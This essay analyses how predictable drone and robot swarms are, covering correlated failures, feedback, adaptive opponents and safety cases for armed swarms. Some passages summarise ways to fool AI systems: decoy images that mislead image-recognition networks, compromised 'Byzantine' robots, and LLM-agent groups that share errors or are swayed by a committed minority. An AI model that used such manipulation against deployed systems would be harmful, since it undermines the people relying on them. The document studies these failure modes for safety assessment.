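In the search of a thousand cells, it makes no difference which drone sees a cell. If any ten of the hundred drones fail to take off, the expected share of cells seen falls from 95.2 to 93.6 per cent. If the planner instead gives each drone ten cells of its own, the swarm covers everything when all the drones fly, but ten failures leave 100 cells unsearched. She can't say which cells until she knows which drones have failed.

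Unlike averaging, redundancy can make a group predictable with only a handful of drones, because it makes success nearly certain. If one hit is enough and each drone independently hits with probability 0.5, five drones succeed about 97 times in 100 and ten succeed about 999 times in 1,000.

How predictable a mission's outcome is depends on the margin between the number of drones it needs and the number expected to arrive. Suppose a mission needs 60 of 100 drones, and each arrives independently with probability 0.7. The mission succeeds about 99 times in 100. If it needed 70 drones, it would succeed only about 55 times in 100, even though each drone is just as unpredictable as before.

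*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates a search by 4 to 20 underwater vehicles, which scan neighbouring sections of the seabed with sonar. Any vehicle may be destroyed or break down at a random moment, and ground counts as searched only if the data get back to base. In one version, the vehicles work alone, so when a vehicle is lost, its data are lost too. In the other, neighbours exchange data where their sections meet, and the survivors rearrange the search after a loss.

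They ran each combination of settings 10,000 times and plotted the average share of ground searched against the number of vehicles. The curves for different settings looked alike but lay far apart. They fell into line once the horizontal axis showed an "effective swarm size", which for vehicles that communicate is

(V × R / (λ × A)) × (N − 1)

Here V is speed, R is the sonar's range, λ is the rate at which each vehicle is lost, A is the area and N is the number of vehicles. The subtraction is presumably there because a lone vehicle has no other vehicle to share with. Without communication, the last factor is N. All the simulations with communication then fell close to one curve, and all those without it fell close to another.

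Vehicles that communicate search nearly the whole area once the effective size reaches about 1, while those that don't communicate need an effective size of more than 10. For example, if a vehicle travels 10 kilometres on average before it is lost, its sonar reaches 10 metres to each side, and the area is one square kilometre, then eleven vehicles are enough with communication. Without it, the search would take more than a hundred, well above the 20 that Clark and colleagues simulated. They assumed that news of a loss reaches every vehicle instantly, so real vehicles would gain less from communication.

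Extra vehicles therefore add much less redundancy if they can't pass on their work. In the silent version, one vehicle could in principle search another's section, but it receives no message that it should.

### Simple curves from complicated battles

Clark and colleagues found similar regularities in two simulated fights. In the first, a swarm of attackers flies at a valuable target and a swarm of defenders comes out to meet it. The drones steer by the positions of their neighbours and shoot at the nearest enemy, and which drones are hit is partly random. In one run, forty attackers beat forty defenders with identical weapons, which was hard to foresee from the rules. The attackers apparently won because they flew around the defenders, while the defenders headed straight for them.

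Yet the average share of attackers that survived followed a simple pattern. It started near 100 per cent for a small number of defenders and fell to zero as that number passed a critical value. The critical value grew in proportion to the number of attackers, and as the 0.6th power of the ratio between the attackers' rate of fire and the defenders'. If the defenders' weapons reached at least 0.6 times as far as the attackers', it was roughly

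5 × attackers × (attackers' rate of fire / defenders' rate of fire)^0.6 × e^(−1.8 × defenders' range / attackers' range)

Clark and colleagues put the number of defenders needed for victory at about twice this value. They imagine a planner who faces fifty attackers and can buy one of two drone models. The first fires twice as fast as the attackers but has two-thirds of their range, and the second equals them in both. The formula gives about 99 drones of the first model or 83 of the second, so the first is the better buy only if it costs less than about 83 per cent as much as the second. The planner should probably treat both numbers as minimums, because about a fifth of the attackers still survive at that ratio on the smooth curve that Clark and colleagues fitted to their results.

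In the second fight, a group of targets scatters and the defenders chase them down. The average time to catch all the targets depended again on an effective size, this time that of the defending swarm. This effective size grew as the number of defenders to the power 3/2, so doubling the defenders multiplied it by about 2.8.

These forecasts are only of averages. An average survival rate of 20 per cent could come from ten of fifty attackers getting through in every battle, or from all fifty getting through in one battle out of five. The difference would matter to a commander who has to fight once. Clark and colleagues leave the spread around the average to future work. They also haven't compared their curves with real drones, and don't claim that the same exponents would hold for other models of combat. They do show that a group outcome can follow a short formula even when it is very hard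 to guess from the rules for individual drones.

### Feedback

The coin-tossing drones are predictable as a group even though none of them has information about the others' choices. Drones that can measure how the group is doing can make it even more predictable.

Suppose 1,000 drones are supposed to divide evenly between the two halves of an area. Every minute, gusts and detours shift a random number of them from one half to the other, with a standard deviation of 10. If nobody corrects these shifts, they accumulate, and after 100 minutes the standard deviation of the number in the northern half is 10 × √100, or 100 drones. Now let the drones compare numbers every minute and send enough of them across to remove half of the imbalance. Halving an imbalance divides its variance by four, so in the long run the variance σ² has to satisfy

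σ² = σ²/4 + 100

The standard deviation σ is then about 12 drones, no matter how long the flight lasts.

The correction can make individual drones harder to predict, because any of them might cross over to restore the balance. In the search for the truck, drone 17 similarly left its strip to replace drone 23. If the planner had forbidden the drones to leave their strips, drone 17 would have been much easier to predict, but she would have been less sure how much ground the swarm would photograph.

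The largest experiment of this kind with real robots used 1,024 tiny laboratory robots called Kilobots. In 2014, a team at Harvard gave them all the same program, which included a picture of a shape, and left them to form that shape on a table. A Kilobot moves on two vibrating motors and can't travel far in a straight line. It can exchange messages with robots up to 10 centimetres away and estimate their distance, but not their direction.

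The team placed four specially programmed robots beside the crowd to mark where the shape should start. Robots on the outer edge of the crowd crept around it until they reached these four. A robot that could measure its distance to at least three robots with known positions, not all in a line, could work out its own position and compare it with the picture. Once inside the shape, it kept moving until it was about to leave or came up against a stationary robot in the same layer. It then stopped and served as a reference point for those that followed.

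With a thousand robots running for hours, some were bound to stall or get pushed out of place. A stalled robot can block the robots behind it. It has no sensor for its own motion, but it can detect that its distance from its neighbours isn't changing as it should, and then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it. A robot that a neighbour has pushed can recalculate its position in a similar way. Without these corrections, such errors could have halted the whole process.

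The full swarm made two shapes, each in about 12 hours and without human help. The Harvard team also ran 11 trials with smaller groups, and in ten of them about a hundred robots formed the same rectangle. The rectangles were about equally accurate, but the robots were packed in different patterns. The program specified only the outline of the shape and never assigned a place to any robot, so small errors by individual robots seldom affected the result.

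All thirteen trials succeeded, but that is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in five, even if the trials were equally difficult. The robots also did things that idealised models don't predict, such as forming traffic jams behind slow robots, and the final shapes were slightly warped. The team could predict the outline fairly well, but not how the robots would form it.

### Randomness on purpose

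Identical drones running the same program tend to do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose ten drones arrive together at ten unsearched cells, and each has the rule "take the nearest, and if several are equally near, take the northernmost". All ten will fly to the same cell. If each drone picks a cell at random instead, its choice is harder to predict, but the group will cover 10 × (1 − 0.9^10) cells on average, or about 6.5, instead of one.

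A designer could also number the drones and send drone 1 to cell 1, drone 2 to cell 2 and so on. This covers all ten cells when every drone is present, but if drone 4 is missing, cell 4 stays unsearched unless the others find out. Random choice is less efficient when every drone is present, but no drone needs to know which others are there.

The Kilobots used randomness in a similar way. If every robot on the edge of the crowd had set off at once, they would have got in each other's way, so the program let only a random subset start moving at any one time. Lerman and colleagues write that when a robot meets an obstacle, the simplest effective policy is to turn through a random angle and drive on.

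A little disorder can also help a group find something better than what it already has. Martinoli and colleagues give the example of ants, most of which follow a scent trail to food. A small percentage stray and sometimes discover a richer source nearby. An observer can't tell which ants will stray, but if none did, the colony would have trouble finding its next food source.

### Do unpredictable drones make a swarm more reliable?

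The Lieber Institute commentary on the Hunter 2-S drone argues that unpredictable drones can make a swarm more reliable because the swarm is harder for an enemy to defend against. Daniel Trusilo of the University of St. Gallen, who wrote it, expects complex AI systems to show emergent behaviour in a real conflict, where communications fail and nobody has a clear picture of the surroundings. He concludes that predictability and reliability aren't all-or-nothing properties, and that anyone assessing a swarm has to consider the level of the assessment. Critics who look at the single drone and supporters who look at the whole swarm can then both have a point.

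Random choices by individual drones can make the result of a mission much easier to predict. Suppose the enemy has one gun, which can cover one of the two valleys and will shoot down every drone that flies through it. If all hundred drones take the same valley, either all of them get through or none do, depending on whether the enemy guesses correctly. If each drone chooses its valley by tossing a coin, about 50 get through whichever valley the enemy covers, and almost always between 40 and 60. When the enemy's guess is no better than a coin toss, the average is 50 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 50 drones if they all take the same valley and 5 if they choose at random.

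The coin isn't always necessary, though. If the gun stays in one valley, a commander who sends 50 drones down each valley gets exactly 50 through. The benefit then comes from dividing the drones between the valleys, and the enemy gains nothing from knowing which drone is where. Unpredictability becomes valuable if the enemy can move the gun between one drone and the next. An enemy who knew which valley each drone would take could then shoot down every one, but if the commander tosses a coin for each drone, the gun will be in the wrong valley about half the time.

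Trusilo's claim is therefore plausible when the enemy can learn and react. For the claim to hold, the drones' unexpected behavior must also help the mission. Drones that wander off at random are hard to anticipate but don't help it.

His claim is about how reliably a swarm achieves its objective, and he doesn't argue that the effects of a reliable swarm are predictable. It is tempting to take that further step, but it doesn't follow. Suppose a hundred drones attack a radar on the edge of a town, and air defences shoot down thirty of them on the way. In one version of the attack, all the drones approach over open fields, so all thirty fall there. In the other, each drone picks its direction at random, and a quarter of the possible directions cross the town. Seven or eight drones should then fall on the town, and probably between 3 and 12. Both attacks might destroy the radar 99 times in 100.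 Only in the second does the commander have to wonder which houses the wreckage will hit, and averaging can't tell her. (Whether a good forecast of the total would make the attack acceptable is another matter.)

The commander's swarm in this example is reliable for destroying the radar. Destroying the radar without dropping anything on the town is a different task, and the 99 per cent figure doesn't apply to it. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues more generally that people should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular user employs it, not just whether it is reliable. A hundred successful attacks on a radar in an empty desert would show that the swarm can destroy radars, but nobody would have had a reason to record where the other drones came down.

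## When does the prediction for the whole group fail?

The planner who expected 40 to 60 of her hundred drones in the northern valley assumed that the drones' coin tosses were independent. Suppose instead that wind in the pass pushes all the drones' choices towards the north on some days and towards the south on others. Over a year, half of the flights still go north, but on any one day most of the drones deviate in the same direction, so their deviations no longer cancel out.

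### Correlated drones

Correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall in step. If two drones each fly north half the time, a correlation of 0.1 means they choose the same valley 55 times in 100 instead of 50. An engineer would need about 400 joint flights to be fairly sure of noticing the difference.

In a large group, even this much matters a great deal. Let each of N drones have a score with variance v, and let every pair of drones have correlation r. The variance of the total is Nv, which comes from the drones separately, plus N(N − 1)rv, which comes from the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

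variance of the average = (v/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

A group of n independent drones would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent drones that would average out equally well:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Drones | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

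With r = 0.1, a thousand drones average out no better than ten independent ones. The standard deviation of the fraction flying north rises from 1.6 percentage points to 16, and buying more drones hardly reduces it, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. (If some pairs are more closely correlated than others, r is the average over all pairs. It can also be slightly negative, as when drones move across to correct an imbalance, and the group is then easier to predict than an independent one.)

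The effective number describes the width of the spread, but a planner who relies on it can badly misjudge the shape. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 2 per cent chance of failing by itself, and on one mission in 500 a software fault brings all of them down. The correlation between any two drones is then about 0.09, and the effective number is about 11. She should expect to lose 22 drones on average, with a standard deviation of 44. But on 499 missions out of 500 she will usually lose between 11 and 29 drones, and on the other one she will lose all 1,000. If she runs 100 trial missions, there is an 82 per cent chance that the fault never appears, in which case her estimate of the correlation will be close to zero.

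A cause that affects every drone at once also limits how much extra drones help. Ten independent drones that each hit half the time will almost certainly hit at least once. If there is also a 1 in 20 chance that a decoy draws all of them away, the chance of at least one hit drops to about 95 in 100, even with a thousand drones.

### Causes that drones have in common

Drones in a swarm usually share their software, including its bugs, and their recognition networks usually learn from the same photographs. If the truck-recognition network relies on shadows, all forty search drones will do worse on the same cloudy day. Buying drones from another company may not help if that company trained its network on the same photographs.

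Other shared causes come from outside the swarm. A cold morning weakens every battery. Jamming cuts off all the drones over the same hill, while those five kilometres away may be unaffected. A good decoy fools every drone with the same recognition software. If the drones share their sightings, one fooled drone can also draw in others that would not have mistaken the decoy for a target.

The correlation between drone failures depends on the conditions. Drones that fail almost independently on a calm test range may fail together once someone jams them.

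In the CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the damage an autonomous weapon could do before anyone can correct it. It depends on the weapon's munitions, speed of attack and range, and on how long the operator takes to intervene. Since a flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical weapon, he argues that armed forces must add up the damage potential of all the weapons of that type operating at the same time. His worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

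A shared flaw can make many weapons fail at once, even when it doesn't raise the average number of failures. Suppose a thousand weapons of different designs each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a mission. On average, one fails per mission. If the weapons are instead identical and share a flaw that makes them all fail on one mission in 1,000, the average is still one per mission, but all the failures happen on the same mission. An army can plan for losing one weapon per mission, but it may not survive losing a thousand at once.

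In Scharre's real example, the onboard computer systems of eight F-22 fighters all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on the type's first deployment to the Pacific. The air force nearly lost all eight. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing hadn't revealed how it would affect the software. The account comes from a retired general's remarks on CNN, so the details may be rough. A forecaster who treated the aircraft as independent, and gave each a 1 in 1,000 chance of a total shutdown, would have expected all eight to shut down together once in 10²⁴ flights.

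Testing removes many such flaws but probably not all. Scharre cites estimates that industry code averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, and that the most rigorous testing reduces this to 0.1 to 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines of code, so even at the lowest rate about 2,000 errors would remain. Software for a small drone is presumably much shorter, and most errors are harmless, but every drone in a swarm has the same errors.

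### A broken robot can be worse than a dead one

One faulty drone can also make the prediction for a group wrong if its neighbours continue to rely on it. Alan Winfield and Julien Nembrini examined this in *Safety in numbers* (2006) because roboticists often claimed that swarms were robust but seldom tested the claim. For a swarm of laboratory robots that stayed together by wireless contact, they listed the ways a robot could fail, such as losing its motors, its radio or everything at once. They used simulations and real robots to study how each failure affected the group.

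A robot that failed completely did little harm, since the others avoided it as an obstacle. A robot whose motors failed while its radio kept working was much worse, because the others still counted it as a member and kept turning back to stay in contact. It could hold the whole group in place.

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Winfield studied a swarm that moves to a beacon without any robot steering towards it. Each robot keeps a little more distance from its neighbours when it can see the beacon than when another robot blocks the light, and it turns back towards the group if it strays. Together, these behaviours make the group drift towards the beacon. Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately caused failures in some robots and combined the trials with a mathematical model of reliability. They found that with the worst kind of partial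 failure, the reliability of the whole system fell quickly as the swarm grew.

An invented example shows how adding robots can make things worse. Suppose each robot's motors fail once in 50 hours on average, and the group needs 20 minutes to pull free of a stuck robot. A group of ten has a failure about every five hours and loses only 7 per cent of its time. A group of a hundred has one every half hour and may spend up to two thirds of its time stuck. In a group of two hundred, a robot fails every 15 minutes, so the next failure tends to come before the group has escaped from the last. If failed robots didn't hold back the others, and the job needed only half the robots, the larger group would be the safer choice.

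This result depends on the task. The robots in both studies had to stay together, whereas drones that search separate strips can leave a stuck neighbour behind. But partial failures can also harm a search. If one of the forty drones looking for the truck crashes, it stops sending messages and another drone takes over its strip. If its camera fogs up instead, it may fly the whole strip and report that the ground is empty. The swarm has then missed a fortieth of the square, and no drone goes back to check. A drone whose battery gauge is stuck at "full" could do more damage, because it would keep winning auctions for strips it can't reach.

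*LLM2Swarm* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2024) uses the term "Byzantine robots" for robots that do not behave as intended, whether because parts have broken or because someone has taken control of them. Engineers can sometimes make these faults harmless. For example, a robot that detects that its motors have stopped can switch off its radio, so that the others treat it as an obstacle. This only works for faults that the robot can detect. To forecast the group's performance, a planner therefore needs to know how the drones are likely to fail as well as how often.

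### Small differences that grow

Averaging makes a group predictable because no single drone has much influence on the total, but feedback that amplifies early choices can give a few drones a large influence. Suppose one drone has already flown into each valley and a hundred more arrive one at a time. Each chooses north with a probability equal to the share of earlier drones that went north. The first arrival has an even chance of going north. If it does, the second goes north with probability 2/3, so a lead tends to reinforce itself. The number of the hundred that go north is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The correlation between any two of their choices is 1/3, so averaging over all hundred reduces the variation only about as much as averaging over three independent drones.

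If each drone enters whichever valley already has more drones, the first drone's choice determines where the rest go. The group then moves as a single drone would, and its direction is as hard to predict as one coin toss.

Feedback that stabilises a group can amplify errors when messages are late. In the earlier example, 1,000 drones were split between two halves of an area, and they compared numbers every minute and removed half of any imbalance. Now suppose jamming delays the counts by three minutes, and the northern half has had 100 drones too many for a while. The drones keep correcting this excess after it has gone. After five minutes the north has 125 drones too few, and after twelve it has 150 too many. The swings continue to grow, although every drone is working perfectly and following the same rule as before.

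Some groups change abruptly because their members react to one another at different thresholds. Suppose each of a hundred drones turns for home when it sees enough others retreating. One turns back by itself after a false alarm, one needs to see one other drone retreating, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first drone sets off the second, the two of them set off the third, and soon all hundred are flying home. If the drone that needed to see one other needed to see two instead, the first drone would go home alone and the other 99 would carry on, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this in 1978 to show how two nearly identical crowds could behave very differently.

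A swarm's radio network can also break up suddenly when conditions get only slightly worse. Suppose 400 drones are scattered at random over 25 square kilometres, and each can reach others within 350 metres. Each drone then has about six others in range on average, and messages can pass from drone to drone across nearly the whole swarm. If jamming reduces the range to 290 metres, the average falls to about four. In a very large random scatter, the network splits into many small clusters when this average drops below about 4.5, and no message gets far. The change is less sharp with only 400 drones, but trials at 350 and 330 metres would still give little warning of what happens at 290.

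Verbruggen describes how an operator could make such a break-up worse by sending a partly fragmented swarm several orders to join together. This could happen because a swarm needs time to coordinate its response, and a command may have different effects depending on when it arrives. Predicting how a swarm will respond to an order therefore requires an accurate picture of the swarm when the order arrives.

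### Opponents that adapt

An enemy can look for the conditions in which a forecast fails. Suppose a swarm fails only when its cameras see a certain pattern of lights, which occurs by chance on one mission in a thousand. The swarm will succeed in about 99.9 per cent of trials. Once the enemy discovers the pattern, he can display it on every mission, and the success rate from the trials will no longer predict how the swarm performs.

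Scharre calls one version of this "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy uses a system's predictable behaviour to trick it. He also describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks confidently identified animals and other objects in pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. An enemy who found such a picture for a swarm's network would have a decoy that might work on every drone, and no human planner would have thought to include it in the trials.

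In *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, Imani and Lan (2026) expect enemies to use AI to plan attacks of this sort. They argue that a coordinated opponent can combine false sensor readings, disrupted messages and misleading feedback about results. Each manipulation may be too small to notice, but the effects can compound over many decisions until the team suddenly breaks down without any obvious component failure. This is a position paper, so they don't measure the danger. The mechanism is plausible, though, because delaying the counts in the balancing swarm by three minutes would set it swinging without damaging any drones.

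Prediction is harder still when a swarm faces an opposing swarm. At a meeting of states at the CCW in April 2016, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, argued that opposing swarms will run secret programs, because revealing a program would make it vulnerable, and that unknown programs behave unpredictably when they compete (ICRAC, 2016). It concluded that nobody can guarantee compliance with the laws of war when autonomous weapons interact, and that no weapons review can test for this.

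Two simple rules show the problem. Suppose the Blue swarm keeps as many drones at the front as it detects at Red's front, and the Red swarm keeps 1.2 times as many as it detects at Blue's. If each team tests its swarm against an opponent that doesn't respond, the number of drones at the front settles at once. But when the swarms meet with ten Blue drones at the front, Red sends 12, Blue matches them, Red increases to 14 or 15, and after thirteen rounds each side has more than a hundred there. At two seconds a round, this takes under half a minute. Either team could have worked this out on paper if it had had both programs.

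In the battles that Clark and colleagues simulated, the attackers' survival followed a simple curve. This doesn't contradict ICRAC, because the swarms had fixed rules and the researchers knew the rules of both sides. If the losing side changed its drones' steering rules after the first battle, the planner would need a new curve before she could trust her forecast for the second.

ICRAC is right that testing can't guarantee what happens against an unknown program, but some forecasts are still useful. Testing against many different opponents can reveal some bad interactions, and a swarm with fifty warheads can't fire more than fifty, whatever the enemy's program does. Commanders have always fought people whose plans they didn't know. The new difficulty is that two swarms can react to each other many times before a commander has understood the first exchange.

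### When every rule is known

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970, is the standard example of a group that is hard to predict even when its rules are known. It runs on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. All other cells are dead at the next step.

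These rules don't include movement, but some patterns of five live cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid forever. Another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into 116 live cells, including several gliders. The game involves no chance and no information is missing, but the practical way to find this out is to run it. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

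An engineer can simulate a drone swarm, but she doesn't know its exact starting state or how wind, late messages and imperfect sensors will affect it. She therefore has to run the simulation many times under different conditions and hope that she has included the ones that matter, because there are too many to include them all. If each of forty drones can be in one of five modes, such as searching or returning, there are 5⁴⁰ combinations of modes, or about 9 × 10²⁷. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need nearly 300 billion years, even without considering the drones' positions.

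Engineers can try to prove something about the group directly, since, as Verbruggen notes, checking the drones one by one doesn't solve the problem. Classic mathematical models for this often fail in practice because the drones don't act in sync, make some choices at random and lack information about the whole swarm. Faults are also hard to reproduce because they may depend on a particular combination of states that never recurs. Verbruggen doesn't regard verification as impossible in principle and says researchers may yet solve the problem.

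Engineers often change the drones' rules a little, run the swarm, and repeat until the group does what they want. The group's behavior can then be quite predictable under the conditions they tested. But they may not know why the rules work, so they may have no good way to tell when the rules will stop working.

### Are swarms inherently unpredictable?

ICRAC told the 2016 meeting that the predictability of autonomous weapons could not be guaranteed "by their very definition". Verbruggen more cautiously describes the "inherent unpredictability of certain kinds of swarms", chiefly those without a central planner.

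Jochen Fromm's 2005 classification of emergent behaviour seems to contradict this. It has four types, and only the last two are unpredictable. Swarm intelligence, as in ant colonies and flocks, belongs to the second type, "weak" emergence, which is predictable in principle. The group and its members affect each other, but someone who knew the rules and conditions could still work out what the group will do, though perhaps only by simulating it.

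The two sides mean different things by prediction. ICRAC wants assurance before launch that the weapons will act lawfully in every situation, including against an enemy whose software is secret. Fromm's classification is about what someone could derive with enough information. That person could know that a swarm will flock but not what shape the flock will take, and even predicting that it will flock becomes difficult near a point where the group changes abruptly. A swarm can therefore be predictable in principle but not predictable enough for a commander to trust.

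Complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, has supplied arguments for both views. In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) traces how armed forces took up its ideas. In complexity science, a system's behaviour doesn't follow simply from its past behaviour, because small causes can have disproportionate effects. But the biologist Stuart Kauffman, one of the field's leading figures, holds that there is order beneath the apparent chaos, and the laws that complexity scientists look for are probabilistic. Hälterlein argues that a robot swarm modelled on nature inherits the risks of a natural swarm along with its advantages. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that any particular swarm will be unpredictable.

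Calling all swarms "inherently unpredictable" is too strong. The Kilobots, for example, formed the intended outline in every trial. Some theorists define emergence as novel behaviour that nobody can predict, but this definition doesn't settle whether all swarms are unpredictable, because it would still be unclear whether the Kilobots' behaviour was emergent.

The objection about opposing swarms still applies even if each swarm fits Fromm's second type and is predictable on its own. Fromm classifies systems by how their parts affect one another, and two swarms fighting each other form a larger system. If both sides learn and adapt, that system might fit better into his third type, which has many feedback loops and isn't predictable.

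In his address to the same states, which IEET published, the technology ethics scholar Wendell Wallach treated predictability as a matter of degree that one could in theory express as a probability. He warned that complex adaptive systems have tipping points at which they reorganise. Scharre likewise considers "unpredictable" a common misdescription of complex autonomous systems, because they may behave predictably and safely in most conditions. But their operators may not know where those conditions end. In the example of the jammed radio network, a forecast could be excellent at a range of 350 metres and wrong at 290, and the planner would need to know that the limit lay between the two.

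### Groups of learned agents

Most of the swarms discussed so far follow rules that engineers wrote. When drones use trained models instead, nobody has a short list of rules for predicting even a single drone. Researchers have begun to study groups of agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested groups of 24 to 200 such agents. They repeatedly paired the agents at random and had each choose a name from a shared list. A pair earned a reward if both agents chose the same name. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds, and none was told that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on shared names without a leader. They also developed strong preferences for particular names, even when the agents had shown none when tested one at a time. A large enough minority that always used another name could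 bring the whole group over to it.

This is good evidence that tests of a single agent can miss a bias in the group, and that a few agents can sway the rest. Its relevance to drones is limited because the agents earned rewards for agreeing, while a search swarm does better if its members go to different places. The agents also didn't face weather, battery limits or collisions. A drone swarm that votes on which object to attack would be a closer match, because an early lead for one answer could also spread through that group.

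Strobel and colleagues gave each simulated robot in a swarm its own copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and showed that the robots could discuss and detect anomalies that nobody had described to them in advance. A human can read the robots' messages, which may make it easier to find out afterwards why the group did something. But a swarm can split into groups that lose contact, and Strobel and colleagues warn that the groups' conversations might diverge so much that the robots no longer understand one another when they meet again. They suggest a shared, tamper-resistant record of decisions as a partial remedy. Their demonstrations show that such swarms are possible, but the researchers didn't measure how often the swarms fail.

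Copies of the same model also don't make statistically independent judgements. In one test, Strobel and colleagues showed GPT-4o a video of robots wandering at random and asked whether they were flocking successfully, and it wrongly answered that they were. If a hundred robots each consulted a copy of that model about the same scene, most might make the same mistake, and a majority vote would then give the wrong answer.

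Speed is a more immediate obstacle. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer suited to such robots, Strobel and colleagues ran a much weaker model that produced 10 to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. A 40-token message would take three to four seconds to write, while a drone flying at 15 metres per second travelled 50 to 60 metres. Better hardware will shorten the delay, but the swarm would still need testing as a group, with its radio links cut and restored, because how the agents' conversations will develop can't be predicted by testing each agent separately.

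## What must a safety argument for a swarm predict?

Anyone who wants to fly a swarm over people, or to arm one, has to persuade someone else that it is safe enough. In aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, engineers often do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument divides one main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence such as test results or a proof. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a safety case for a system that decides whether small drones may take off. That safety case's main claim is that a drone can carry out its mission safely under specified conditions.

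The main claim about the forty drones searching for a stranded truck might be that they can search the square by daylight, in winds of up to 10 metres per second, without injuring anyone. The smaller claims might be that no two drones collide, that none falls on a person and that none leaves the square. An assessor then looks for defeaters, which are reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence. For example, if the drones avoided one another in a hundred trials with working satellite navigation, jamming of the navigation signal would be a defeater.

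A safety case needs forecasts only of the hazards, and an upper limit for each is often enough. The planner's forecast that the swarm will photograph 90 per cent of the square may be excellent but irrelevant to the argument, unless someone's life depends on finding the truck.

### Hazards of one drone and hazards of the group

A safety argument for a swarm must predict what individual drones will do, because two drones are enough for a collision and one is enough for a wrongful strike. Forty drones form 780 pairs, and a claim that they will keep a safe distance fails if any one pair gets too close, so it isn't enough to know that neighbouring drones are usually about 800 metres apart. Similarly, a good forecast of how many targets the swarm will destroy doesn't rule out a drone attacking a house or an ambulance instead of its target.

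Congestion is a hazard of the group. Suppose the forty drones return together to one landing pad, each landing takes 30 seconds, and each drone has 15 minutes of battery left. Thirty land safely, and the last ten run out of power in the air. An engineer who inspected each drone separately would find nothing wrong with any of them. To prevent the accident, the planner has to predict how many drones will arrive together, but not which ones. Fragmentation is another hazard of the group. If the radio network splits, a recall order reaches only the drones still in contact with the operator, and the others carry on with the mission.

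A single drone may stray outside the mission area because its compass is faulty, or the whole swarm may stray because an enemy is broadcasting false navigation signals. The safety case needs a failure rate for single drones to cover the first possibility and an analysis of what the drones have in common to cover the second. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) explicitly includes straying in the safety case for robots that work beside railways, which has to show that the robots keep out of operational areas.

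A safety argument must set stricter limits on more severe hazards. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) applies severity targets from civil aviation to a search-and-rescue swarm. A single drone must crash out of control less than once in 10 million flight hours, and several drones must collide less than once in a billion. Failure to detect the search target counts as minor, with a limit of once in 1,000 hours. Averaging and spare drones help most with finding the target, which has the loosest limit of the three.

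### A hundred strike decisions

Suppose an armed swarm makes 100 decisions to strike on each mission, and each decision has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong (these figures are invented). On average, the swarm makes 2 wrongful strikes per mission. If the errors are independent, the number of wrongful strikes has a variance of 100 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The probability that all 100 decisions are right is 0.98^100, or 13 per cent, so 87 per cent of missions include at least one wrongful strike.

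Now suppose that fog or a new kind of decoy affects many decisions on the same mission, so that any two errors have a correlation of 0.1. When one decision is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong is about 12 per cent instead of 2. The correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, which raises the standard deviation to 4.6.

To find the chance of a mission without errors, an engineer also needs a model of how the errors cluster. A common choice is the beta-binomial model. Each mission gets its own error rate at random, and the decisions on that mission are then wrong independently at that rate. The rates follow a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). An average of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.1 give a = 0.18 and b = 8.82. On about half of all missions, the error rate is then below 0.2 per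 cent, but on about one mission in 18 it is above 10 per cent. The chance that all 100 decisions are right is

(8.82/9) × (9.82/10) × (10.82/11) × … × (107.82/108)

which comes to about 0.63. Only 37 per cent of missions therefore include a wrongful strike.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of wrongful strikes | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 4.6 |
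| Missions with at least one | 87% | 37% |
| Average number on those missions | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Missions with ten or more | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 16 |

Over a thousand missions, each swarm should make about 2,000 wrongful strikes, so the two look the same in a safety case that gives only the average. The correlated swarm looks better for a claim that most missions have no wrongful strikes, but far worse for a claim that no mission has ten. Whoever writes the safety case therefore has to specify whether it limits the average, the share of missions with any wrongful strikes, or the number in any one mission.

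A perfect forecast of the average number of wrongful strikes doesn't protect any particular person. Suppose the software identifies 98 of 100 targets correctly on every mission but always mistakes the other two, which are ambulances, for missile launchers. The forecast of 2 wrongful strikes is then exactly right every time, even though both ambulances are certain to be struck with their crews.

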